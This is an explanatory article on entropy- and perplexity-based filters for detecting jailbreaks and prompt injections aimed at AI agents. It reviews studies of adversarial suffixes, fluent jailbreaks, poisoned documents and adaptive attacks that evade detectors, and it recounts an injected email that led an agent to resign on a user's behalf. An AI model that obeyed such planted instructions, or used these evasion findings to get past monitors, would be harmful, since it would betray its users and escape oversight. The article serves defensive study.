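# Entropy-based filters for manipulated inputs to AI agents

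## What entropy measures and how a filter uses it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that reads inputs and acts on them by, for example, answering mail, editing files or steering a machine. Other people can alter many of those inputs. An entropy-based filter tries to catch altered inputs by measuring how improbable or unpredictable the data are, without judging what they mean. Researchers have tried such filters on user prompts, emails, web pages, retrieved documents, camera images and sensor readings.

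OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an internal test of Atlas, a web browser in which an agent can click and type on the user's behalf. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to look for weaknesses planted an email in a user's inbox, with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, followed its instructions and resigned for the user. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else.

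A person reading that email would probably find it odd. A filter can detect the tampering only if it leaves a statistical trace that a program can measure without understanding the email. Whether the tampering leaves such a trace depends on what the program measures.

### Surprisal and entropy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that actually comes is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

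surprisal = −log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Surprisal is also called negative log-likelihood in many machine-learning papers.

Entropy is the average surprisal that a probability distribution leads one to expect:

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

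Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, includes a worked example in which a source emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with fixed probabilities.

| Letter | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| D | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |

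The last column adds up to an entropy of 1.75 bits. Shannon also gave a binary code for the four letters (0, 10, 110 and 111), in which the length of each code word equals the letter's surprisal. Surprisal can therefore be read as the number of binary digits an ideal code uses for a symbol. Four equally likely letters would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four letters, and entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain.

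A program can compute entropy before the next token is seen, because entropy depends only on the distribution, but it can compute surprisal only after the token is known. Psychologists who study reading use the same distinction. In *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) estimated both quantities with a language model and compared them with the time people spent on each word. Surprisal helped to predict reading times in all four datasets and entropy in three, which suggests that readers partly prepare for a word before they reach it.

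For a filter, the gap between surprisal and entropy can matter more than either alone. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If the unlikely token then appears, its surprisal is 6.6 bits, far above the entropy, because the model was nearly certain of the other token. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely instead, as might be roughly true where a surname comes next, the entropy and the surprisal of any of those tokens are both about 10 bits, though nothing unusual has happened. A filter that used surprisal alone would rank the surname as more suspicious than the unlikely token in the first case.

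### Perplexity

Total surprisal grows with length, so a long harmless email would outscore a short malicious one. Most text filters therefore average the surprisal over all tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this mean under a given language model. If the model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the mean is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. This is the same perplexity as if every token had been one of four equally likely options. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) uses natural logarithms and raises e instead of 2, which gives the same number.

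Averaging over a whole text can hide a short garbled passage. If an email of 480 tokens averages 4 bits per token and an attacker adds 20 garbled tokens at 12 bits each, the mean rises only to 4.32 bits. The perplexity rises from 16 to about 20, a difference that a change of topic could easily produce. One way to counter this dilution is windowed perplexity, which measures perplexity over short stretches of the text and takes the highest value.

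### Unusual text and deceptive text

A perplexity score describes a text and a model together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, makes it possible to separate their contributions. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ ( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

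Let P be the source that produces a text and Q the model that scores it. The source determines how often each token comes up, and the model determines what surprisal it receives, so the mean surprisal is −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x). Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits this into two familiar terms:

mean surprisal = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The left-hand side is called the cross-entropy. It depends on the model even when the letters stay the same. For Shannon's four letters, it is 1.75 bits per letter if the model has the correct probabilities. If the model gives every letter a probability of 1/4, the cross-entropy is 2 bits, and the extra 0.25 bits is the divergence. If the model has the order backwards, with 1/8 for A and B, 1/4 for C and 1/2 for D, the cross-entropy is 2.625 bits.

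The identity describes an average over everything the source might produce, and a single text can have a mean surprisal above or below that average. Shannon proved that if the source is statistically uniform and the model is correct, the mean surprisal of a long text will almost certainly be close to the entropy. This guarantee doesn't cover short texts, which is a problem for a filter that has to judge a subject line or a two-word prompt.

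So a high score can have two innocent causes. The source may be varied, with a large H(P). Shannon's example from literature was *Finnegans Wake*, which he set at the opposite extreme from Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words. Or the model may predict the text badly, with a large D(P‖Q). The digits of π are an extreme case. Shannon pointed out that a program that computes them has zero entropy, because each digit is fully determined. But a model that hasn't learned the rule and treats all ten digits as equally likely will give every digit a score of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, all of which comes from D(P‖Q).

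Programming code and rare languages raise scores in the same way when the model saw little of them in training. Alon and Kamfonas measured this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They compared ordinary prompts with adversarial suffixes, strings found by automated search that an attacker appends to a request to make a model comply. The suffixes scored high, but so did harmless prompts that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages, or that were only a word or two long. Some of these harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks.

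A low score does not prove that an input is safe, either. If an attacker changes one digit of the account number in an email that asks for a payment, the wrong digit scores about 3.3 bits, the same as the right one would, because the model had no way to predict the right digit. A false sentence in ordinary business prose can also score low, because its words are probable and its grammar is sound, and the probabilities do not measure whether it is true.

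In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, at any of five thresholds. The jailbreak had succeeded in 346 of those records. Poisoned documents, which an attacker plants in a collection so that a system retrieves them and answers wrongly, can also have low perplexity. On one set of documents in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), the planted ones were less unusual than the clean ones. Their perplexity clustered around 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, while the clean ones had a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1.

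### The parts of a filter

Every filter of this kind starts with a reference model, the Q in the identity above. For text, this is usually a language model, which can be much smaller than the one that runs the agent. For sensor data, it may be just a table of how often each reading occurs. The filter also needs a statistic that turns the model's probabilities into a score, a threshold above which (or sometimes below which) the score sets off an alarm, and an action to take in response. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 as the reference model and perplexity as the statistic, and tried thresholds of 400 and 1,000.

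Choosing the threshold takes the most care. Alon and Kamfonas had attack examples to tune against. An operator who has none can still calibrate on benign inputs, meaning inputs that no adversary has altered, however unusual they look. The operator scores a sample of them and sets the threshold at the value that, say, 1% exceed. With a sample of 1,000 inputs, that threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so a few very unusual documents can change it a lot.

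Calibration also holds only for traffic that resembles the sample. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines trained prompt-injection detectors rather than entropy filters, but entropy filters face the same problem. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of the harmless text that tools returned to the agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Since a single alarm is enough to halt a task, the detector would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

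Shannon called a source "mixed" when it combines several sources, each with consistent statistics. An inbox with newsletters, invoices, server logs and letters in Finnish is mixed. Each kind of message has its own entropy and its own divergence from the reference model, so a threshold that suits newsletters may flag every server log. Operators can address this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of input, provided they can tell the kinds apart and have enough benign examples of each.

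The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what the filter does when it flags an input. It might block the input, remove the suspect passage, send it to a slower check or ask the user. OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential steps, such as making a purchase or sending an email. Operators can tolerate more unnecessary questions, which take the user a few seconds to answer, than unnecessary blocks, which can end the task.

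### Measures of accuracy

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that a filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. If high scores count as suspicious, lowering the threshold flags more attacks but also more benign inputs. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

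Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, and it depends on how common attacks are. If a filter flags 90% of attacks and 1% of benign inputs, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, it flags 90 attacks and 99 benign inputs, for a precision of 48%. If only 10 of the 10,000 are attacks, the same filter flags 9 attacks and about 100 benign inputs, and its precision drops to 8%. Attacks made up less than 1% of the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas collected, and the share could be far lower for an agent that reads ordinary office mail.

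Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. Suppose three attacks score 9, 7 and 3, and two benign inputs score 5 and 2. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a benign input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

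An AUROC below 0.5 means that benign inputs tend to score higher than attacks. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, but the operator would have to know beforehand whether the next attack will score low or high. A rule that flags low perplexity is also most likely to flag clear, well-written text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* makes this objection about a collection of financial texts, where the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones.

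A filter can also have a good AUROC and still be useless. If every attack scores higher than exactly 95% of benign inputs, the AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that only 1% of benign inputs exceed would catch none of the attacks. For an agent that reads thousands of messages a day, the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate is more informative than the AUROC.

### Static and adaptive attacks

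All of these measures depend on which attacks the researchers used. A static attack is designed without regard to the filter being tested, while an adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows about the filter and wants to get past it. Alon and Kamfonas used static adversarial suffixes, which they generated by running published attack code with its default settings. They noted that the suffixes would probably have lower perplexity if someone reconfigured the code to reduce it. Their detection rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't take perplexity into account.

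By the cross-entropy identity, messages drawn from a distribution A have mean surprisal H(A) + D(A‖Q). An adaptive attacker chooses A, and any text that the reference model predicts well will pass the filter. But the text must also work on the agent, and fewer texts meet both conditions than meet one. A filter may therefore make attacks slower to find or less effective even when it cannot stop them. The size of this effect has to be measured by experiment, and a high detection rate against static attacks does not establish it.

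Attackers also differ in how much they know. GPT-2 is public, so anyone can compute the same perplexities as a GPT-2 filter, although the threshold may stay secret. OpenAI describes human attackers as trying strategies, learning from the outcomes and repeating what succeeds. It built its automated attacker to work the same way, testing attacks on a simulation of the agent before settling on a final one.

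Some static attacks still pass. Alon and Kamfonas also tested a classifier trained on perplexity and prompt length against 23 readable jailbreaks that people had written by hand. The classifier missed all 23, although their writers were targeting GPT-4, not a perplexity filter.

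## Perplexity filters on user prompts

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues released greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a program that automatically searches for adversarial suffixes. Until then, people had mostly found jailbreaks by trial and error. GCG looks for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, and the search doesn't favour readable strings. The results are jumbles of word fragments, stray punctuation and half-finished phrases. Many of them worked on commercial chatbots even though the search had run on openly available models.

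A language model gives such gibberish very low probabilities, so filtering prompts by perplexity was a possible defence. Two groups tested perplexity filters against GCG that same year.

### One threshold for the whole prompt

Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG for 50 hours on one graphics processor and obtained 1,407 attack prompts. For comparison, they collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests to search Python code. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. A small group scored below 18 because they still contained the search's starting suffix, a row of twenty exclamation marks, which a model can easily predict after the first few. Alon and Kamfonas set these prompts aside because they found no sign that the exclamation marks worked as an attack. All the remaining attacks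 scored above 200.

They rated each filter by its F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. If TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of benign prompts flagged, then

F2 = 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP)

The best single threshold was 997, and rounding it to 1,000 gave an F2 score of 87.2% on the test set. A threshold of 400 gave 83.3%. Alon and Kamfonas also published both scores with the human-written jailbreaks excluded, and comparing the two sets of scores gives approximate counts. At 400, the filter seems to have caught nearly all of the 359 GCG suffixes in the test set and flagged about 260 of about 26,000 ordinary prompts. That is a false-positive rate of 1%, but about four in ten alarms were false, even though more than one prompt in a hundred was an attack. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 99 in 100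 alarms would be false.

To reduce the false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffixes, and its F2 score of 94.2% implies at most one or two false alarms. Length helped because most of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were very short, whereas a GCG attack contains a complete request and a suffix, so it is never very short.

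### Why longer attacks score lower

When Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length on logarithmic axes, the attack prompts fell along a straight line, with longer prompts scoring lower. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, repeated their measurements and argued that much of this pattern comes from the averaging itself. An attack prompt has a fluent request of varying length and a garbled suffix of nearly constant length. If the request has little effect on the probabilities of the suffix, which the post calls a big assumption, the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity is a weighted average:

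log PPL(prompt) ≈ ( r · log PPL(request) + s · log PPL(suffix) ) / (r + s)

Here r and s are the numbers of tokens in the request and the suffix. The post tests the idea with prompts simulated from typical values for these four quantities, with some random variation. The requests had about 14.5 tokens and a perplexity of 10, and the suffixes had about 28 tokens and a perplexity of 25,000. The simulated points lay almost exactly on top of the real ones.

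The formula also predicts what happens when the same suffix follows a longer request:

| Tokens in request | Tokens in suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | 28 | about 1,730 |
| 100 | 28 | about 55 |
| 500 | 28 | about 15 |

This matters for the classifier because the attacks that Alon and Kamfonas generated were at most about 60 tokens long, so a classifier trained on them has learned to detect only short attacks. A prompt with the same suffix after a page of ordinary text would fall among the benign prompts, and adding length as a second feature can't recover the signal lost in averaging. The post reports this effect in a more varied public collection of GCG prompts, some almost 2,000 tokens long. Near 1,000 tokens, prompts with a suffix became hard to distinguish from the same prompts without one.

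### Scoring short windows

Windowed perplexity avoids most of this dilution. Suppose that a prompt has 480 tokens of ordinary text with a mean surprisal of 3 nats, followed by a 20-token suffix with a mean of 9 nats. (A nat is the unit of surprisal under natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) The mean over the prompt is

(480 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 500 = 3.24 nats

The suffix therefore raises the prompt's perplexity only from about 20 to 25.5, but a ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of e⁹, or about 8,100.

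Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a whole-prompt filter and a windowed filter on five openly available chat models. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts sent to it, so no separate reference model was needed. The windowed filter split each prompt into consecutive ten-token chunks and flagged the prompt if any chunk's perplexity was too high.

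Both filters took their thresholds from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The whole-prompt filter's limit was the highest perplexity of any request in the collection, and the windowed filter's limit was the highest perplexity of any window. Both filters therefore let all of these requests through by design. They are meant to detect suffixes and leave plainly worded requests to the model's own training.

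The filters stopped almost all ordinary GCG attacks. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time on the model Vicuna and 96% of the time on Guanaco. The whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of them on any of the five models, and the windowed filter let through none.

The false-positive rates were much worse. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rate depended heavily on the scoring model, ranging from 2.5% for ChatGLM to 16.2% for Guanaco with the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues called the loss of about one benign query in ten untenable. They suggested that an operator could send flagged prompts to another defence, such as a model that paraphrases them, instead of discarding them.

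Part of the problem may be the calibration. AdvBench requests are fairly uniform English sentences, so the highest score among them is a poor guide to the range of prompts users type. Calibrating on a varied sample of benign prompts would help, but it would probably raise the threshold, which might let some attacks pass.

Short windows also have a cost that no choice of calibration set removes. An average over ten tokens varies much more than an average over 500. If the surprisals in ordinary text were independent and had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the mean of 500 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.13 nats and the mean of ten tokens 0.95 nats. A long prompt also has many windows, and only the highest counts. Suppose that each ten-token chunk of harmless text has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. A 500-token prompt has 50 chunks, so the chance of a false alarm is

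1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

To bring this down to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until only about 0.02% of chunks exceeded it. A 5,000-token prompt would need an even higher threshold.

Improbable tokens also tend to cluster in real text. A licence key or a quotation in another language can fill a whole window. Averaging over the prompt hides such passages as well as adversarial suffixes, while a short window exposes both and so can flag harmless prompts. Google's *Gemini* researchers expected the same problem with code, web addresses and mathematics when they scored the emails that an agent retrieves (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

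The position of the windows also matters. If a ten-token suffix is split evenly between two chunks, and the rest of each chunk is ordinary text at 3 nats, both chunks average 6 nats and score only about 400, compared with 8,100 for a chunk containing the whole suffix. A suffix of 19 tokens or more always fills at least one ten-token chunk. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by sliding the window one token at a time, so that one window always covers exactly the ten-token stretch with the highest perplexity. This also increases the number of windows in which harmless text can trigger a false alarm.

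### Labelling individual tokens

Any fixed window length suits some attacks better than others. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) presents a method that uses no windows. The method labels each token as ordinary or adversarial based on the token's surprisal and its neighbours' labels.

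The surprisal of a single token is a poor indicator of manipulation, because ordinary prose contains improbable words and a garbled suffix contains some predictable ones. The suffix stands out because it has many improbable tokens close together. One of the two algorithms that Hu and colleagues designed uses this clustering in an optimization problem, searching for the labeling of the whole prompt with the lowest total penalty.

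In a simplified version with made-up penalties, labelling a token as ordinary adds its surprisal to the total, labelling it as adversarial adds a flat 6 nats, and every change of label between neighbouring tokens adds 5 nats.

- A single word with a surprisal of 9 nats stands in the middle of an ordinary sentence. Calling it adversarial would save 3 nats but require two changes of label, at a cost of 10, so the word stays ordinary.
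- Twenty tokens with a mean surprisal of 9 nats stand at the end of the prompt. Calling them all adversarial saves 60 nats and requires one change of label, at a cost of 5, so the whole stretch becomes adversarial.
- One token inside that stretch has a surprisal of only 2 nats. Calling it ordinary would save 4 nats but cost 10 for two more changes, so it stays adversarial along with its neighbours.

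The other algorithm uses a probabilistic graphical model, which treats the labels as uncertain and linked to one another. It can give each token a probability of being adversarial, and a heat map can show these probabilities over the text. Unlike a single score for the whole prompt, this lets an operator see which passage caused an alarm and perhaps remove only that passage.

The method still depends on improbable tokens. It should be less likely to flag a rare surname than a windowed filter with a low threshold, because one strange word isn't enough to change the labels. It would probably flag a twenty-character licence key as an attack, and it would miss a suffix made of probable words.

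### What a perplexity limit costs the attacker

The GCG attacks described so far were static. Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, in which the search rewarded both low perplexity and agreement from the model, with an adjustable weight between the two. They tested this version on 100 AdvBench requests.

At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The attacker had little room to raise the weight, because at 0.1 a twenty-token suffix already worked only about as often as the harmful request with no suffix, and at higher weights it did worse. The search had trouble making a suffix both fluent and effective. Attacks on image classifiers rarely meet this difficulty, because an attacker can adjust continuous pixel values by tiny amounts, whereas replacing one token with another is a much coarser change.

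Shorter suffixes gave the attacker a better trade-off between making the attack work and passing the filter. The last column of the table estimates how often an attack would do both, assuming the two outcomes are independent.

| Tokens in suffix | Attack worked | Passed the windowed filter | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% | 9% |

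The two outcomes may well not be independent, since the most fluent suffixes could also be the weakest. Even so, ten tokens was clearly the best of the three suffix lengths for the attacker. Fixed chunks may have contributed, because a ten-token suffix can straddle two of them, while a twenty-token suffix always fills at least one. Jain and colleagues also tried windows of 2, 5, 15 and 20 tokens and found that a ten-token window worked best on average, although the result depended heavily on the length of the attack.

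These figures apply to one search program with a limited computing budget. Jain and colleagues allowed it 513,000 model evaluations, the same number Zou and colleagues used, and noted that GCG already needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. They argued that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if it can't stop every attack. They left open whether better search programs would remove the defender's advantage.

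A perplexity limit can also give researchers a common rule for comparing attacks. They currently report different measures, such as fluency, running time, length or the number of queries to the model, so it is hard to tell which attack is stronger. Under an n-gram perplexity threat model, an attack counts only if its text stays below a fixed perplexity limit. The perplexity comes from an n-gram model, which estimates a token's probability from how often it followed the preceding one or few tokens in a large body of text. Because this involves no neural network, the limit stays the same whichever model is under attack, and researchers can trace a high score to specific word combinations that are rare in that text.

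The limit's effect on the attacker is then the share of successes an attack loses by staying below the limit, or the extra computing it needs to win them back. But an n-gram model looks at only a few tokens at a time, so a text whose word pairs are all common can pass even if the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

### Fluent attacks

By 2025, attackers no longer had to start from gibberish. Mura and colleagues compared several kinds of jailbreak on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, before and after applying a sliding-window filter. The filter used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to compute perplexity over ten-token windows. They set the threshold so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts exceeded it, which means the three highest-scoring prompts determined it.

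The table gives their results for one target, Vicuna-13B. An attack counts as successful after filtering only if it passes the filter and obtains the harmful answer.

| Attack | Added length | Success before filter | Success after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | – | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| GCG suffix | 106% | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| SAA (long template and suffix) | 2,637% | 84.9% | 3.1% |
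| AutoDAN (long role-play template) | 4,679% | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting by a language model) | 521% | 66.0% | 18.9% |
| TAP (PAIR with branching and pruning) | 647% | 70.0% | 14.5% |
| LatentBreak (light rewording) | 6% | 74.8% | 66.7% |

AutoDAN's designers meant its prompts to read naturally and reported a low average perplexity. The prompts contain a great deal of fluent text, but the sliding window catches them because they also contain a ten-token stretch to which the reference model assigns very low probability. PAIR and TAP prompts are readable too, and the filter also blocked most of their successful attacks. After filtering, both succeeded less often on Vicuna-13B than the plain request, which the filter never flagged.

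Across the 13 target models, the filter removed between 1% and 24% of LatentBreak's successes. LatentBreak changes a few words of the request while preserving its meaning, so the prompt stays short and has few places where the perplexity could jump. Mura and colleagues did not include perplexity in the search, and they expect that doing so would make the attack even harder to detect. The attack requires access to the target model's internal activations, which an attacker has for an openly published model but not for most commercial ones.

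Suffixes can be fluent as well. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) examines suffixes that take little computation to find and work across many requests and models. Their perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary instructions, so a filter that scores the whole prompt against Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000 is not enough to stop them. Scoring only the suffix would help somewhat, but its starting point isn't known in advance.

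A filter on the model's response was far more effective in the same experiments. When Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize harmful content, checked the responses, the average success rate over 13 models fell from 76.9% to 17.5% for the new suffixes and from 64.7% to 8.5% for GCG. The wording of the suffix mattered less at that stage because a harmful answer is recognizable however the user obtained it.

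The zero detections across 3,000 records in *Breaking the Assumptions* support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker than the number of records implies. The audit used 100 jailbreak prompts on six models, and five thresholds would give exactly 3,000 records. If so, the perplexity filter judged only 100 different texts. The audit also counts a jailbreak as "semantic" only if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text, which excludes the prompts that such a filter was most likely to catch. The result still shows that working jailbreaks of this kind circulate publicly, since the prompts came from more than 40 public sources and nobody had tuned them against a filter.

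Some fluent suffixes produce a weaker signal that lasts longer than a single window. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses CUSUM to look for a sustained rise in token entropy. CUSUM is a running total that grows when values stay above their usual level.

### Adaptive tests of other prompt detectors

Many newer detectors ignore a prompt's perplexity and examine the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors against an attacker who had full knowledge of each one and used the GCG search to optimize against it. They didn't test a perplexity filter this way, so their measurements don't show how it compares with the others. It appears only in an overview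 table, which lists it as not robust to adaptive attacks.

HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the state that precedes a refusal. HSF applies a small classifier to the model's last layer, and SaP checks whether the internal state stays inside a learned safe region. GradSafe examines gradients, which describe how the model's output would change if its parameters changed slightly. The fifth detector, manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), is the paper's own. At each layer of the model, it finds the known benign prompts closest to the new one, and it flags the new prompt if their ranking changes unusually from layer to layer.

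Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a sample of 200 ordinary prompts. They then measured how many adaptive attacks each detector caught on two target models. In a separate test, they counted false alarms on harmless prompts that look malicious because they contain words associated with crime or violence.

| Detector | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks caught, Vicuna | False alarms on harmless prompts that look malicious |
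|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% | 32% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% | 9% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% | 2% |

On Vicuna, the four older detectors caught none of the attacks, which still obtained harmful answers between 81% and 92% of the time. Evading detection reduced the attacks' success much less here than in the perplexity experiments of Jain and colleagues. An internal state has thousands of dimensions, so the search has many ways to satisfy the detector and still change the answer, whereas a windowed perplexity limit constrains the text itself, token by token. The two experiments used different models and search settings, so their figures don't allow a direct ranking.

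MTK's advantage also calls for caution because the attack on it was less direct. Its ranking step has no gradient, so the attacker had to optimize a substitute for the real score, while attacks on the other detectors targeted their own scores or something close to them. A better substitute might lower MTK's detection rate. Adaptive tests by people who didn't design MTK would be more convincing.

The harmless prompts that look malicious came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of questions that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. The test included three more detectors. SelfDefend, which uses another language model to judge the prompt, had the highest false-positive rate, flagging 55% of these prompts but only 4% of ordinary ones. GradCuff flagged 12% of the OR-Bench prompts and SmoothLLM 4%. SaP and SmoothLLM flagged slightly fewer of these prompts than of ordinary ones, so the problem doesn't affect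 every detector. MTK had some advantage, because a quarter of the benign examples in its reference collection also came from OR-Bench. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, false alarms fell, but most of those detectors also caught fewer attacks. SaP's detection rate dropped from 73% to 41%.

A perplexity filter would probably make different mistakes. One of the example questions, "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", is ordinary English, and the word "criminal" is not improbable in it. Probability alone gives no grounds for flagging it over a question about his school. The filter is more likely to flag a harmless line of code or a two-word prompt.

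## Watching token entropy as a prompt is read

A fluent suffix may make a language model only slightly less certain than usual, but keep it that way for fifty or a hundred tokens. No short window of such a prompt stands out, and averaging over the whole text can hide the change. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, of University College London, built CPD Online to add up these small deviations until they are large enough to notice. CPD stands for change-point detection, the branch of statistics that studies how to find when a series of measurements begins to behave differently.

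CPD Online tracks the model's entropy at each position in the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that ordinary requests, and even plainly worded harmful ones, have entropy similar to that of the operator's instructions. Automatically generated suffixes often raise the entropy and keep it high. The proposed reason is that high entropy gives an attacker's search program more plausible tokens to choose from, so it can look for an effective string without producing gibberish. An entropy of 3 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, while 1 nat is equivalent to choosing among fewer than three.

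### The running total

In most chat systems, the operator places a fixed text, the system prompt, before every user message. CPD Online uses the entropies of the system prompt's tokens as its baseline. It computes their median, μ, and their median absolute deviation (MAD), their median distance from μ. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives σ, an estimate of the standard deviation that a few extreme values can't distort much.

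Suppose a system prompt has five tokens, with entropies of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 nats. The median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so σ is about 1.5. The ordinary mean and standard deviation are 3.4 and 2.9, mostly because of the outlier, 9.

The program then standardizes the entropy H of each token in the user's message:

Z = (H − μ) / σ

It adds these values to a running total W, which starts at zero and can't fall below it:

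W = max(0, previous W + Z − k)

The constant k, known as the slack, makes the total less sensitive to small rises. The main experiments used k = 0. The program raises an alarm as soon as W reaches a threshold h. This is the CUSUM method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection, such as checking a factory's output. Here is a short example with k = 0 and h = 3:

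| Token | Z | Previous W + Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 (alarm) |

CPD Online estimates that the suffix began just after the last token where W was zero. In the example, that was token 2, so the estimated start is token 3. Entropy clearly jumps at token 4, so the estimate is probably one token early.

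Realistic thresholds are much higher than 3. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used h = 43.9 in their plots for Llama 2 7B. If the total starts at zero, a suffix with an average Z of 1 needs 44 tokens to reach that threshold, and one with an average of 0.5 needs 88. The total usually rose quickly for GCG suffixes and more gradually for fluent ones.

### Results on prompts with matched perplexity

The test set contained 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request followed by a suffix from one of five programs. GCG supplied 200, some of them also optimized to get past Llama Guard. AutoDAN (200) builds a readable suffix token by token, and AdvPrompter (312) trains a small language model to write suffixes. BEAST (100) tracks several promising continuations as it searches. AutoDAN-HGA (200), a separate program from AutoDAN, recombines successful prompts with a genetic algorithm.

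Alshaalan and Rodrigues took 1,012 benign prompts from TyDiQA, a multilingual set of questions, and OpenOrca, a set of instructions. They matched the distribution of these prompts' perplexities to that of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. This matching put the AUROC of whole-prompt perplexity near 0.5, so the result does not measure how well perplexity would detect attacks in ordinary traffic.

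The experiments used six open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The comparison method was windowed perplexity, with the best window for each model chosen from 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens. The scores are averages over five test portions, with thresholds set on the rest of the data.

| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed filter, F1 / AUROC | CPD Online, F1 / AUROC |
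|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
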